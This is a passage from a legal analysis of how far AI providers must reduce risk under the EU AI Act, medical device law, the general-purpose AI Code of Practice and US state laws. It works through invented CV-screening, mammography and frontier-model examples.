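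If technical feasibility is the only limit, the €500,000 is irrelevant and the provider must adopt A and B, because auditors can read the CVs and engineers can retrain the system. C is also feasible, and because Article 9 has no benefit-risk qualifier, a strict reader might require it too. The provider's best defence is that a screening system which passes on every doubtful CV no longer does what employers bought it for.

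| Reading of Article 9(5) | Measures required |
|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | A |
| ALARP, factor of 2 | A |
| ALARP, factor of 3 | A, B |
| Technical feasibility, if usefulness counts | A, B |
| Technical feasibility, if usefulness does not count | A, B, C |

The provider would have a weak argument that the audit as a whole is a test rather than part of design, and so falls outside the feasibility duty. The audit's purpose is to supply data for retraining, and retraining is plainly development. The provider might rely on Article 9(8), under which providers test their systems against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the intended purpose. If it had set its threshold at 1% wrongful rejections, the system would already pass. The argument would be stronger for an audit that only produced a report.

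The calculation also depends on valuing each rejection at €100. Above €250, the audit would pass even a break-even test. The provider chooses this value, and there is no equivalent of HSE's standard value for a death. An average also does not show who bears the harm. If most of the rejected applicants are women returning from parental leave, the system may be discriminating against them, and a small average loss does not make that acceptable.

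Prinzie raises the same difficulty in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a forum for standards experts, using the example of an AI system that decides who can enrol on a course. Prinzie observes that there are many methods for setting an acceptable risk to health but few for fundamental rights, and that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing somebody's rights. Ebers adds that a right is either infringed or not, whereas risk management uses degrees and averages and can overlook severe harm to individuals.

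Supporters of the economic reading accept that providers cannot quantify every such harm, and would have them combine calculations with written reasons. That is sensible, but it gives up much of the precision that made a cost-benefit test attractive. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes a framework, from the institute and Carnegie Mellon University, that is also meant to combine the protection of fundamental rights with the cost of regulatory measures and the legitimate purposes of providers and deployers. For the screening system, the separate requirement of acceptability matters most here, because even if cost could excuse the provider from the audit, the provider would still have to justify selling a system it knew rejected women unfairly.

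### The draft European standard

Fernández (2025) leaves the question of cost to technical standards. The relevant standard is prEN 18228, on risk management for AI systems, which a joint CEN and CENELEC committee is writing at the Commission's request. According to *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the standard translates the Act's requirements into a structured process for managing risk.

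The committee sent out a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May 2026. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Its table of contents lists clauses on the management policy behind those criteria, the hierarchy of risk control, and the evaluation of overall residual risk. An annex covers setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights.

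ISO 14971 takes this approach, and the committee says it built on established principles of product safety. As a result, if the question is left to the standard, the provider may still have to answer it. Two companies selling similar CV-screening systems could follow the same process, set different criteria and reach opposite conclusions about the audit.

The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society", according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces the draft's definitions. A provider therefore cannot define acceptability by its own budget. The committee also bases the state of the art on generally accepted good practice, as device law does, so the screening provider could avoid the audit if hardly anyone in the industry carried one out.

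The committee also defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, which it notes can occur without actual detriment. If the software rejected a woman because of her sex, it would harm her even if she would never have got the job. The €100 in the example represents only a lost chance of an interview, so it would not include that harm.

Nobody can yet rely on the standard. The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments until 9 July, while DIN's German catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026), gives a comment period from 11 September to 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards lists publication for 30 March 2027. The committee warns that the text may change, and even after publication the standard will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

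The Commission could then face the same choice as in 2010. If the final standard lets providers rely on cost and the Commission thinks Article 9 does not, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard or restrict the citation. Like the device standard, the draft has an Annex ZA, which would be the obvious place for a warning about cost.

### Guidance from the Commission

The European Commission's summary of Article 9 says that risk management measures aim to eliminate or reduce risks through design, mitigation and information for users. It does not mention technical feasibility or cost, and the Commission notes that the summary is not legally binding.

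Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 9. The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which Teichmann expected in 2026, are separate and would not settle how far a provider must reduce risk. Ebers sees guidelines and standards as ways to introduce the balance that the Act lacks. The Commission could try this, as it did in its machinery guide, but it would have to explain how a limit described as technical can depend on cost.

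## Which rule applies to a medical device that contains AI?

Until 2 August 2028, only device law governs how far manufacturers must reduce the risks of a medical device that contains AI. From that date, most such devices must also meet Article 9 of the AI Act. For health risks, the two duties usually lead to the same result, but Article 9 has no benefit-risk limit and also covers fundamental rights. The Commission has proposed exempting devices from Article 9, so the overlap may never take effect.

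### When both laws apply

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if a notified body must assess that device before sale. The main guidance on how the AI Act and medical device law overlap is MDCG 2025-6, from the coordination group of national device authorities (MDCG, 2025). The AI Act's board of member states also endorsed the guidance, but it is not binding.

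The second condition covers all devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, as well as class I devices that are sterile, take measurements or are reusable surgical instruments. It also covers all in vitro diagnostics except non-sterile tests in the lowest class. MDCG notes that most devices with AI are in class IIa (class B for diagnostics) or above, so most are high-risk. If a hospital builds a system only for its own use and meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR, it needs no notified body, so Article 9 of the AI Act does not apply. One condition is that no device on the market meets its patients' needs equally well, so a hospital cannot normally avoid Article 9 by copying a system that a company already sells.

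The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) narrowed the first condition. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In an infusion pump, software that detects air in the line is a safety component, while software that only rearranges the menus probably is not. The change matters less for software that is itself a device, such as a program that analyses scans.

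### How the duties combine

Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets a manufacturer carry out the risk management required by the Act within the procedures it already has under device law. Article 8(2) allows the same for testing, reporting and documentation. The manufacturer draws up one technical file, and the device's notified body checks compliance with both laws in one assessment.

These provisions reduce paperwork without lowering either standard. MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to use them but still expects full compliance with both laws. If one law requires more than the other, the manufacturer has to meet the stricter requirement.

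Two passages suggest that MDCG sees little difference between "as far as possible" and "in as far as technically feasible", though it does not compare them. When it discusses human oversight, which the AI Act requires, it uses the MDR's three steps and the words "as far as possible". It also writes that both laws require manufacturers to address risks that can "reasonably be mitigated", a limit found in Article 9(3) of the AI Act but not in the MDR's general duty. A court would probably give this loose wording little weight.

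A surgeon who oversees a surgical robot can normally override it, but MDCG warns in the same guidance that the software of a highly autonomous robot should not allow intervention at critical moments if that would leave the patient at risk. An override available at every moment is technically feasible but would make the operation more dangerous, so reducing risk can't mean adding every feasible safeguard.

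In 2023, the standards bodies AAMI and BSI published BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. Because it is only a guide to a risk management process, it cannot change how far the law requires a manufacturer to reduce risk. According to MDCG, these devices are distinctive because a manufacturer can estimate a model's error rate only from data. The data must therefore represent the patients who will use the device, including in age, sex and ethnicity. The manufacturer should also look for groups of patients for whom the model performs worse, and keep monitoring the device after sale.

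In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council call on the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on applying Articles 8(2) and 9(10) to products that other EU laws already cover.

### An image-reading system

In this hypothetical example, where all the figures are invented, a system reads 100,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year, of which 600 show cancer. It gives each image a score from 0 to 100, and the clinic calls the woman back for more tests if the score reaches the alert threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer cancers but causes more false alarms, which bring worry, further imaging and sometimes a biopsy. Suppose one missed cancer does as much harm as 200 false alarms.

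| Alert threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| 60 | 60 | 7,000 | 19,000 |
| 40 | 50 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 99,400 | 99,400 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 causes 100 more false alarms for each extra cancer found, which is worthwhile. Lowering it from 60 to 40 causes 1,300 more for each extra cancer found, which would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. Under the MDR, the manufacturer must therefore lower the threshold to 60 but may stop there.

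The AI Act also leads to a threshold of 60, but by different reasoning. Article 9(5) requires the manufacturer to reduce the risks it has identified and to judge the overall residual risk. Missed cancers and false alarms both harm health, and a threshold of 60 minimises the two harms together. If missed cancers were the only risk, the manufacturer would have to set the threshold at 0, which is technically feasible, and raise an alert on every image.

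Both results depend on the figure of 200, which neither law gives. If a missed cancer were as bad as 1,400 false alarms, the manufacturer would have to lower the threshold to 40. Article 9(8) at least requires it to set its test thresholds before it sees the results. For example, it might commit to missing no more than 10% of cancers.

The two laws also seem to treat cost the same way. Suppose the manufacturer could spend €5m retraining the system so that it finds five more cancers a year with no more false alarms. Under the MDR, the cost probably wouldn't justify leaving the system as it is, and on the most natural reading of Article 9(5) of the AI Act, it wouldn't there either. Even if a court decided that the AI Act allows cost-benefit analysis, the manufacturer would still have to satisfy the MDR. The dispute over whether Article 9(5) allows manufacturers to consider cost therefore matters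 less for medical devices than for CV-screening software, which no similar law covers.

### Where the two duties could conflict

A conflict could arise when a measure removes a benefit without creating a new risk. Cancers are harder to see in dense breast tissue. Suppose that, at a threshold of 60, the system misses 30 cancers in images of dense tissue, and a radiologist reading them alone would miss 50. The manufacturer could program the system to leave these images to the radiologist. The system would then make 30 fewer errors, but clinics would miss 20 more cancers.

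The MDR lets the manufacturer reject this change because the lost benefit (the cancers that only the system would have found) is greater than the risk removed. Article 9 of the AI Act does not mention lost benefits. Declining the images is a technically feasible design change that eliminates a risk posed by the system, so on a strict reading of Article 9, the manufacturer would have to make it.

The MDR excuses the manufacturer from making the change but does not prohibit it. The manufacturer could comply with both laws by restricting the system's intended purpose to women without dense tissue, but the product would then help fewer women.

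A court would probably try to avoid that outcome, perhaps by holding that a design that leaves more cancers undetected is not "adequate" under Article 9(5). The argument from intended purpose under Article 9(6) is weaker here because the manufacturer defines that purpose.

### Fundamental rights

Under the MDR, harm to health is weighed against benefit to patients. Article 9(2) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, also requires the manufacturer to identify risks to fundamental rights, which include the right not to suffer discrimination. For example, suppose 100 of the 600 cancers are in women from an ethnic minority, and the system misses 20 of these (20%) but only 40 of the other 500 (8%).

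Device law takes some account of this difference, because every missed cancer counts as harm and the clinical data must represent the intended patients. But if the manufacturer only adds up the harm, 60 missed cancers count the same whoever has them. Under the AI Act, the unequal distribution of missed cancers among patients can itself be a risk.

The manufacturer has three ways to narrow the gap:

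- **A lower threshold for the minority only.** Suppose this finds 10 more cancers but causes 4,000 more false alarms. At 200 false alarms per cancer, it does more harm than good, so the MDR excuses the manufacturer from it. It is technically feasible, however, and reduces the minority's miss rate from 20% to 10%, so the AI Act might require it. All the extra false alarms would fall on the same women, which makes it debatable whether their treatment has become fairer.
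- **A higher threshold for everyone else.** If the system missed 20% of cancers in both groups, the rates would be equal, but clinics would miss 60 more cancers. This would breach the MDR, and it is hard to see how it could comply with the AI Act, which protects health too.
- **Retraining on more images from the minority.** If this finds more cancers without more false alarms, both laws point to it, whatever it costs.

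Retraining is clearly the best of the three, but it may not close the gap. The manufacturer would then have to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for a more equal miss rate. It cannot use the MDR's benefit-risk balance to decide this, because a benefit to the majority does not compensate the women whose cancers the system misses.

The manufacturer needs to know patients' ethnicity to measure the gap, and ethnicity is sensitive data. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added Article 4a, which allows providers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. That condition suits testing and retraining better than a separate threshold, which would require clinics to keep recording each woman's ethnicity.

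Notified bodies will also face the question of whether a device infringes fundamental rights, a new kind of question that clinical evidence alone cannot answer. According to MDCG, validation under the AI Act includes verifying that the device does not infringe these rights.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety legislation. The later date applies to medical devices and replaces the 2 August 2027 given in the 2025 guidance. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place.

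Some software is on both lists, such as an emergency triage system that is also a medical device. The MDCG gives the device route precedence for conformity assessment, which suggests that the later date applies, but a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier one.

Devices already on sale may stay outside the Act for longer. Under Article 111(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a high-risk system sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. In 2025, MDCG assumed that the date of sale had to be checked for each individual unit. The European Parliament and Council have since explained in a recital that selling one unit before the relevant date is enough. If the manufacturer lawfully sells one copy of the image-reading system in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design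 without meeting Article 9. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which could matter for public hospitals.

The Omnibus could also narrow the overlap before it begins. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt, by 2 August 2027, delegated acts (secondary legislation) that specify where Articles 9 to 15, among others, may apply to a lesser extent. The acts may allow this only where the product's own law gives equivalent or higher protection and overall protection does not fall.

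The Commission could argue that the MDR is equivalent to Article 9 of the AI Act on risks to health, because the MDR's benefit-risk limit excuses manufacturers only from measures that would leave patients worse off. A critic could reply that the two duties are not equivalent, because Article 9 has no such exception. The MDR has no comparable duty to manage risks to fundamental rights, so that part of Article 9 would probably still have to apply. The MDR might then govern the risk that the image-reading system misses cancers, and the AI Act the risk that it discriminates.

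### The Commission's proposal for devices

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and (EU) 2017/746* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, would go much further. It would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, where the high-risk duties apply in full, to Section B. Only the provisions named in Article 2(2) of the AI Act would then apply to devices, and these do not include Article 9.

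The MDR's formula would then be the only general duty to reduce a device's risks. The manufacturer of the image-reading system could reject the dense-tissue change without having to consider Article 9. Article 9 would also no longer require it to manage the risk of discrimination, though the European Commission could create a new duty to do so. The Commission says it may set AI requirements for devices "where needed", taking the AI Act's requirements into account.

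The recital in the device proposal is weaker than what the European Parliament and Council decided for machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B, but it also requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The recital contains no such obligation or deadline.

The proposal would also place some software in a lower risk class. Software that moved into class I and didn't need a notified body would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if the MDR stayed in Section A.

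The proposal does not appear to change the MDR's wording on risk reduction. The European Commission's summary of the amendments lists changes to the MDR's Annex I on nanomaterials, cybersecurity and digital information, but none to "as far as possible" or the benefit-risk ratio. The summary may not cover every amendment, but it would probably mention a change to the central safety duty. The Commission objects to the cost of certification and paperwork, which it says can lead manufacturers to withdraw devices that patients need.

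When Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in the summer of 2026, they left the MDR and IVDR in Section A of Annex I. Their disagreement about Annex I had delayed a deal expected in late April, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Their decision on machinery shows that they are willing to take a whole product sector out of Article 9, but it is weak evidence of what they will do about devices, which are the subject of a separate legislative procedure. A manufacturer planning a product for late 2028 should assume for now that it will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the MDR or IVDR.

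## How far must frontier AI developers reduce risk under present rules?

No EU rule now in force requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to reduce risk as far as possible or to a level as low as reasonably practicable. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to "assess and mitigate" certain large-scale risks but does not specify how far they must reduce them. Most leading developers have also signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to reduce each risk to a level they have themselves defined and justified as acceptable, but usually no further.

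### Article 55

The phrase "in as far as technically feasible" appears in Article 9, which applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as CV-screening software. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is the trained program, and a system is a product built on it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale.

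The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces Article 55(1), which contains four duties. The provider must evaluate its model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

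Of the duties in Article 55, only the one on cybersecurity mentions a level of protection. "Mitigate" could in principle mean any reduction. If a developer lowered the yearly chance that its model would help somebody carry out a biological attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 110, it would have mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word. A court would be unlikely to accept that as enough, since the Act aims at a high level of protection, but Article 55 does not specify how much reduction is enough. Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice, whose measures must be proportionate to the risks.

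These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Article 55*, a page in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. Article 9 will not apply to anyone until December 2027.

### When a frontier model comes under Article 9

A frontier model can still be part of a high-risk system. If a recruitment company builds CV-screening software on another developer's model, the company is the provider of the system and must comply with Article 9. The model's developer remains subject to Article 55 and must also provide enough technical information for the company to meet its obligations.

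If the developer itself sells the screening software, it has to comply with both Article 9 and Article 55. Article 9 would govern the risk that the software rejects women unfairly, and Article 55 the risk that the underlying model helps somebody build a weapon. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that takes a general chatbot and gives it a high-risk purpose also becomes a provider with duties under Article 9. A chatbot that nobody intends for a high-risk use stays outside Article 9, no matter how capable its underlying model is.

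### How developers set the threshold under the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, deals with Article 55. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that this part of the Code would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

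*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to adopt a written framework for managing systemic risk. The signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For each risk, it runs tests and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

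The signatory then compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For the four risks above, the criteria must include measurable "tiers" defined by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A tier for biological weapons might be the point at which a model can guide a novice through most of the laboratory work. The signatory must explain how using these tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

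Samwald and colleagues do not define "acceptable". The international committee behind ISO 14971 likewise left device manufacturers to write their own criteria. A signatory must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but two developers could still justify different tiers for the same danger.

### The safety margin

The signatory must apply its criteria with a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin has to allow for possible increases in the model's capabilities after the assessment, capabilities the tests may have missed, and ways users may find around the safeguards.

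Suppose a developer sets its tier at 60% on a test of laboratory skills, and its new model scores 52%. If earlier tests have underestimated models by up to 10 points, the true score could be 62%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. These figures are invented, as the Code gives none. HSE gives similar advice on uncertain ALARP calculations.

### If the risk is unacceptable

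A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that they will soon be unacceptable, then before going ahead it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

This rule makes no exception for expensive safeguards, so above the threshold, a signatory that cannot afford adequate safeguards must not release the model. Proportionality does not change this much. In the recital on proportionality, Samwald and colleagues apply it to the degree of scrutiny, particularly the detail of documents and reports, and do not mention weighing a safeguard's price against the harm it prevents. Small companies get simpler reporting but may not accept more risk.

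### Must mitigation continue once the risk is acceptable?

On the most natural reading, a developer need not reduce risks further once they are acceptable. The full assessment has four steps: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and, "if" they are not, add safeguards and start again. The general commitment to "appropriate" safety measures has the same end-point, because those measures are meant to ensure that the risks are acceptable.

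Suppose a developer's criteria include a risk estimate, which the Code permits. After it installs a filter, the yearly chance that its model enables an attack killing 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000, and the developer has justified that level as acceptable. A second monitoring system would halve the chance at a cost of €300,000 a year. It would prevent 0.05 expected deaths a year, worth €100,000 at €2m per death. (All these figures are invented too.)

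| Rule | Is the second system required? |
|---|---|
| As far as possible | Yes, because it works |
| ALARP, factor of 10 | Yes, because the limit is €1m |
| Break-even test | No, because it costs three times its benefit |
| Code of Practice | No, because the risk is already acceptable |

The Code can thus require less than ALARP when risk is below the threshold and more when risk is above it. If the developer had set its limit at 1 in 20,000, it would have to either adopt the second system, even at €300m a year, or keep the model off the market.

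Three parts of the Code qualify this stopping point. First, the signatory must keep monitoring the model and reassess it after serious incidents or near misses, so a risk that was once acceptable may later become unacceptable.

Second, under one recital, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. "State of the art" is more demanding here than in device law, where it means generally accepted practice. Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research and technology, "beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't defend a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors use the same one. But the recital concerns the quality of measures and does not clearly oblige developers to keep reducing a risk once it is acceptable.

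Third, signatories must meet a separate minimum for security. They must protect their models against, among others, a team of about ten experienced hackers with up to €1m and several months. An appendix lists the measures, and a signatory that omits one must achieve the same objective another way. A developer is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

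### Earlier drafts of the Code

The drafters do not seem to have taken either formula from product safety law. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the first draft made measures proportionate to the provider's size and capacity. The second draft, of December 2024, called for proportionality "taking into account both benefits and risks". Under one of its recitals, every commitment was also to be interpreted as intended to ensure the "most effective" mitigation of systemic risks. Of all this wording, the recital comes closest to a duty to do everything possible, but it guided interpretation and imposed no separate duty.

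The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the aim of keeping risks "within acceptable levels". It also came closest to weighing costs, in a principle that the burden of a measure should not be "excessive" compared with its purpose. This resembles gross disproportion, but the drafters meant it to guide their own decisions about what the Code should demand, not to give developers a reason to leave out a safeguard. The recital on proportionality in the final Code does not repeat it.

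The drafters also strengthened the commitment on deciding whether to proceed. In the third draft, signatories would use the comparison with their criteria "to inform" this decision, whereas the final text requires them to base it on whether the risk is acceptable.

The final chapter contains one "as possible" formula, in its glossary, which requires test results to be "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the setting where the developer runs the tests. Samwald and colleagues apply this maximal standard to measuring risk, but require developers to reduce risk only to an "acceptable" level.

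### Who is bound, and since when?

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Companies that have not signed the Code are still bound by Article 55 if their models fall under it. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*). The Commission has accepted the Code as adequate, so it would probably judge alternatives against it. Meta, for example, could propose different criteria, but it would have to explain why they protect people as well as the Code's do.

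The Commission could not enforce these duties at first. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can request information, demand access to models or order recalls from 2 August 2026. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, indicates that enforcement begins a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

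Supervision is also looser than for medical devices, because a signatory to the Code needs no certificate before release. It sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time it releases the model, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. If the AI Office finds the threshold too lenient, the public may already be using the model by then.

### What developers' own frameworks promise

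Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks before the Code required them. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The developers mainly commit to thresholds, though some qualify these by comparison with competitors.

- **Anthropic** promised, in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels". It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.
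- **OpenAI** requires, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model with "High" capability. It may relax them if a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI remains more protective than the rival.
- **Google DeepMind** sets critical capability levels in its framework of September 2025. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a written safety case before release.
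- **Meta** commits, in its framework of July 2025, to withhold a high-risk model until safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level. Its most serious category depends on whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, which also involves a comparison with what others already offer.
- **xAI** used numerical limits in its August 2025 framework. For dangerous biological and chemical queries, for example, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20.

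The word "sufficiently" makes "sufficiently minimize" a threshold, unlike "minimise" in EU product law. None of these central promises requires balancing risk reduction against cost, as ALARP does.

The comparisons with competitors are hard to reconcile with the Code, under which a signatory may proceed only if the risks from its model are acceptable. The Code makes no exception for a company that is falling behind its competitors. A signatory could argue that its model adds little risk when an equally dangerous one is already available, but the Code does not clearly support this argument outside the security exemption. Anthropic's new policy therefore does not release Anthropic from the commitment it made by signing the Code.

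### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies mitigations based on its assessments. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how far the developer must reduce the risk.

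New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have read "unreasonable" as allowing it to weigh the cost of precautions, as in negligence law. Later amendments replaced that prohibition with duties close to California's. The new duties take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

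| Rule | What the developer must do | Who sets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 of the AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Nobody |
| Code of Practice | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | The developer, with reasons given to the AI Office |
| California's law | Publish a framework and comply with it | The developer |
| New York's law, as amended | Much the same as in California, from 2027 | The developer |

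### Is anyone bound to go below the threshold?

The best argument that developers must reduce risk further than their own criteria require is the wording of Article 55. It requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and does not add "until they are acceptable". Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore argue that a developer who ignored a cheap and effective safeguard had not properly mitigated the risk, even if the risk met the developer's own criteria.

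The Commission has made that argument difficult for itself. It endorsed the Code as adequate, and when it invited developers to sign, it told them that it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code and promised them "greater predictability" (European Commission, 2025). A signatory that followed every step could fairly object to a demand for more. The Commission would have a stronger case if it argued that the threshold was too lenient, because the Code requires the developer to justify that threshold.

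At present, developers probably have no general legal duty to keep reducing a frontier model's systemic risks once those risks are acceptable. The Code's security measures are a partial exception for its signatories. From December 2027, Article 9 will also require a developer that builds its model into a high-risk system to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but only the risks of that system.

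## Should frontier AI risk be reduced whatever the cost?

For risks of mass harm, there is a good case for making developers spend far more on safety than a break-even test requires, but a weaker case for ignoring cost altogether. A duty that ignores cost prevents developers from using expense as an excuse, but it sets no point at which they have done enough. ALARP does set one, but applying it requires estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. A duty qualified by the product's benefits suits medicine better than frontier AI, because the victims of an AI catastrophe may have gained little from the model that caused it. An absolute limit on risk, combined with a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit, would solve some of these problems.

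### A €50m safeguard

Suppose a developer could add a monitoring system that costs €50m a year. It would make it less likely that somebody uses the model to cause a catastrophe with losses of €1 trillion. Call the reduction in the yearly chance *d*. (These figures are invented.) The system then prevents an expected loss of *d* × €1 trillion a year, and each kind of duty has its own threshold:

- **Break-even analysis** requires the system if *d* is at least 0.00005 (1 in 20,000), the point at which the expected loss prevented reaches €50m.
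- **ALARP with a factor of 10** requires it if *d* is at least 0.000005 (1 in 200,000).
- **A cost-blind duty** requires it if *d* is above zero and engineers can build it.

Nobody has records of such catastrophes from which to calculate *d*, so the developer asks experts. Their estimates run from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, a hundredfold range.

| Estimate of *d* | Expected loss prevented per year | Cost as a multiple of that loss | Break-even | ALARP, factor of 10 | Cost-blind duty |
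|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | €100,000 | 500 | Not required | Not required | Required |
| 0.000001 | €1m | 50 | Not required | Not required | Required |
| 0.00001 | €10m | 5 | Not required | Required | Required |

On every estimate, the system fails a break-even test but would be required under a duty that ignores cost. Whether ALARP requires it depends on which estimate is used, because the ALARP threshold falls within the range of estimates.

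Averaging the range does not help much. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 0.00000505, and ALARP narrowly requires the system. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, the average is about 0.000002, the spending limit is about €22m, and the developer can refuse it. No evidence shows which average is right.

In practice, British law would probably require the system. Under HSE's approach, the company has to show gross disproportion, and a developer whose estimates fall on both sides of the threshold has not shown it. But this depends on the regulator seeing the whole range of estimates. If the developer submits only the low ones, the regulator needs staff who know enough to challenge them.

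### The case for ignoring cost

Under ALARP, the developer usually supplies the cost figure, and it knows much more than any regulator about its engineers' time, its computing bills and the sales it would lose. Suppose it counts a delayed release as part of the cost and reports €150m a year instead of €50m. The ALARP threshold rises to 0.000015, which is above the highest estimate of *d*, so the developer has turned an uncertain case into a clear refusal without changing the risk. It would gain nothing by inflating the cost under a cost-blind duty.

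The developer would also bear little of the harm. It saves €50m every year for certain by leaving the system out, while most of a €1 trillion loss would fall on people who have never dealt with the developer. Bankruptcy limits what it could be made to pay. So although an ALARP calculation counts a death equally whoever dies, the developer has a reason to believe the experts with the lowest estimates.

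Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer ALARP but concede much of this. They accept that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainty in favour of lower costs, and that the symbolic force of "as far as possible" may counteract this bias. They also point to Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted. They describe its reasons as purely commercial, because it did not want OpenAI to outcompete it. They allow that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that competition rather than the public interest decided the matter.

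A duty that ignores cost would not remove that pressure. A developer that cannot cite expense can still claim that a safeguard does not work, that it is not technically possible, or that *d* is zero. Outsiders with limited access to the model may find those claims as hard to check as claims about cost.

### The cotton dust case

American law has for decades included a duty that largely disregards cost. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government, when it regulates toxic substances at work, to set the standard that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health. The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted those words in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as the cotton dust case.

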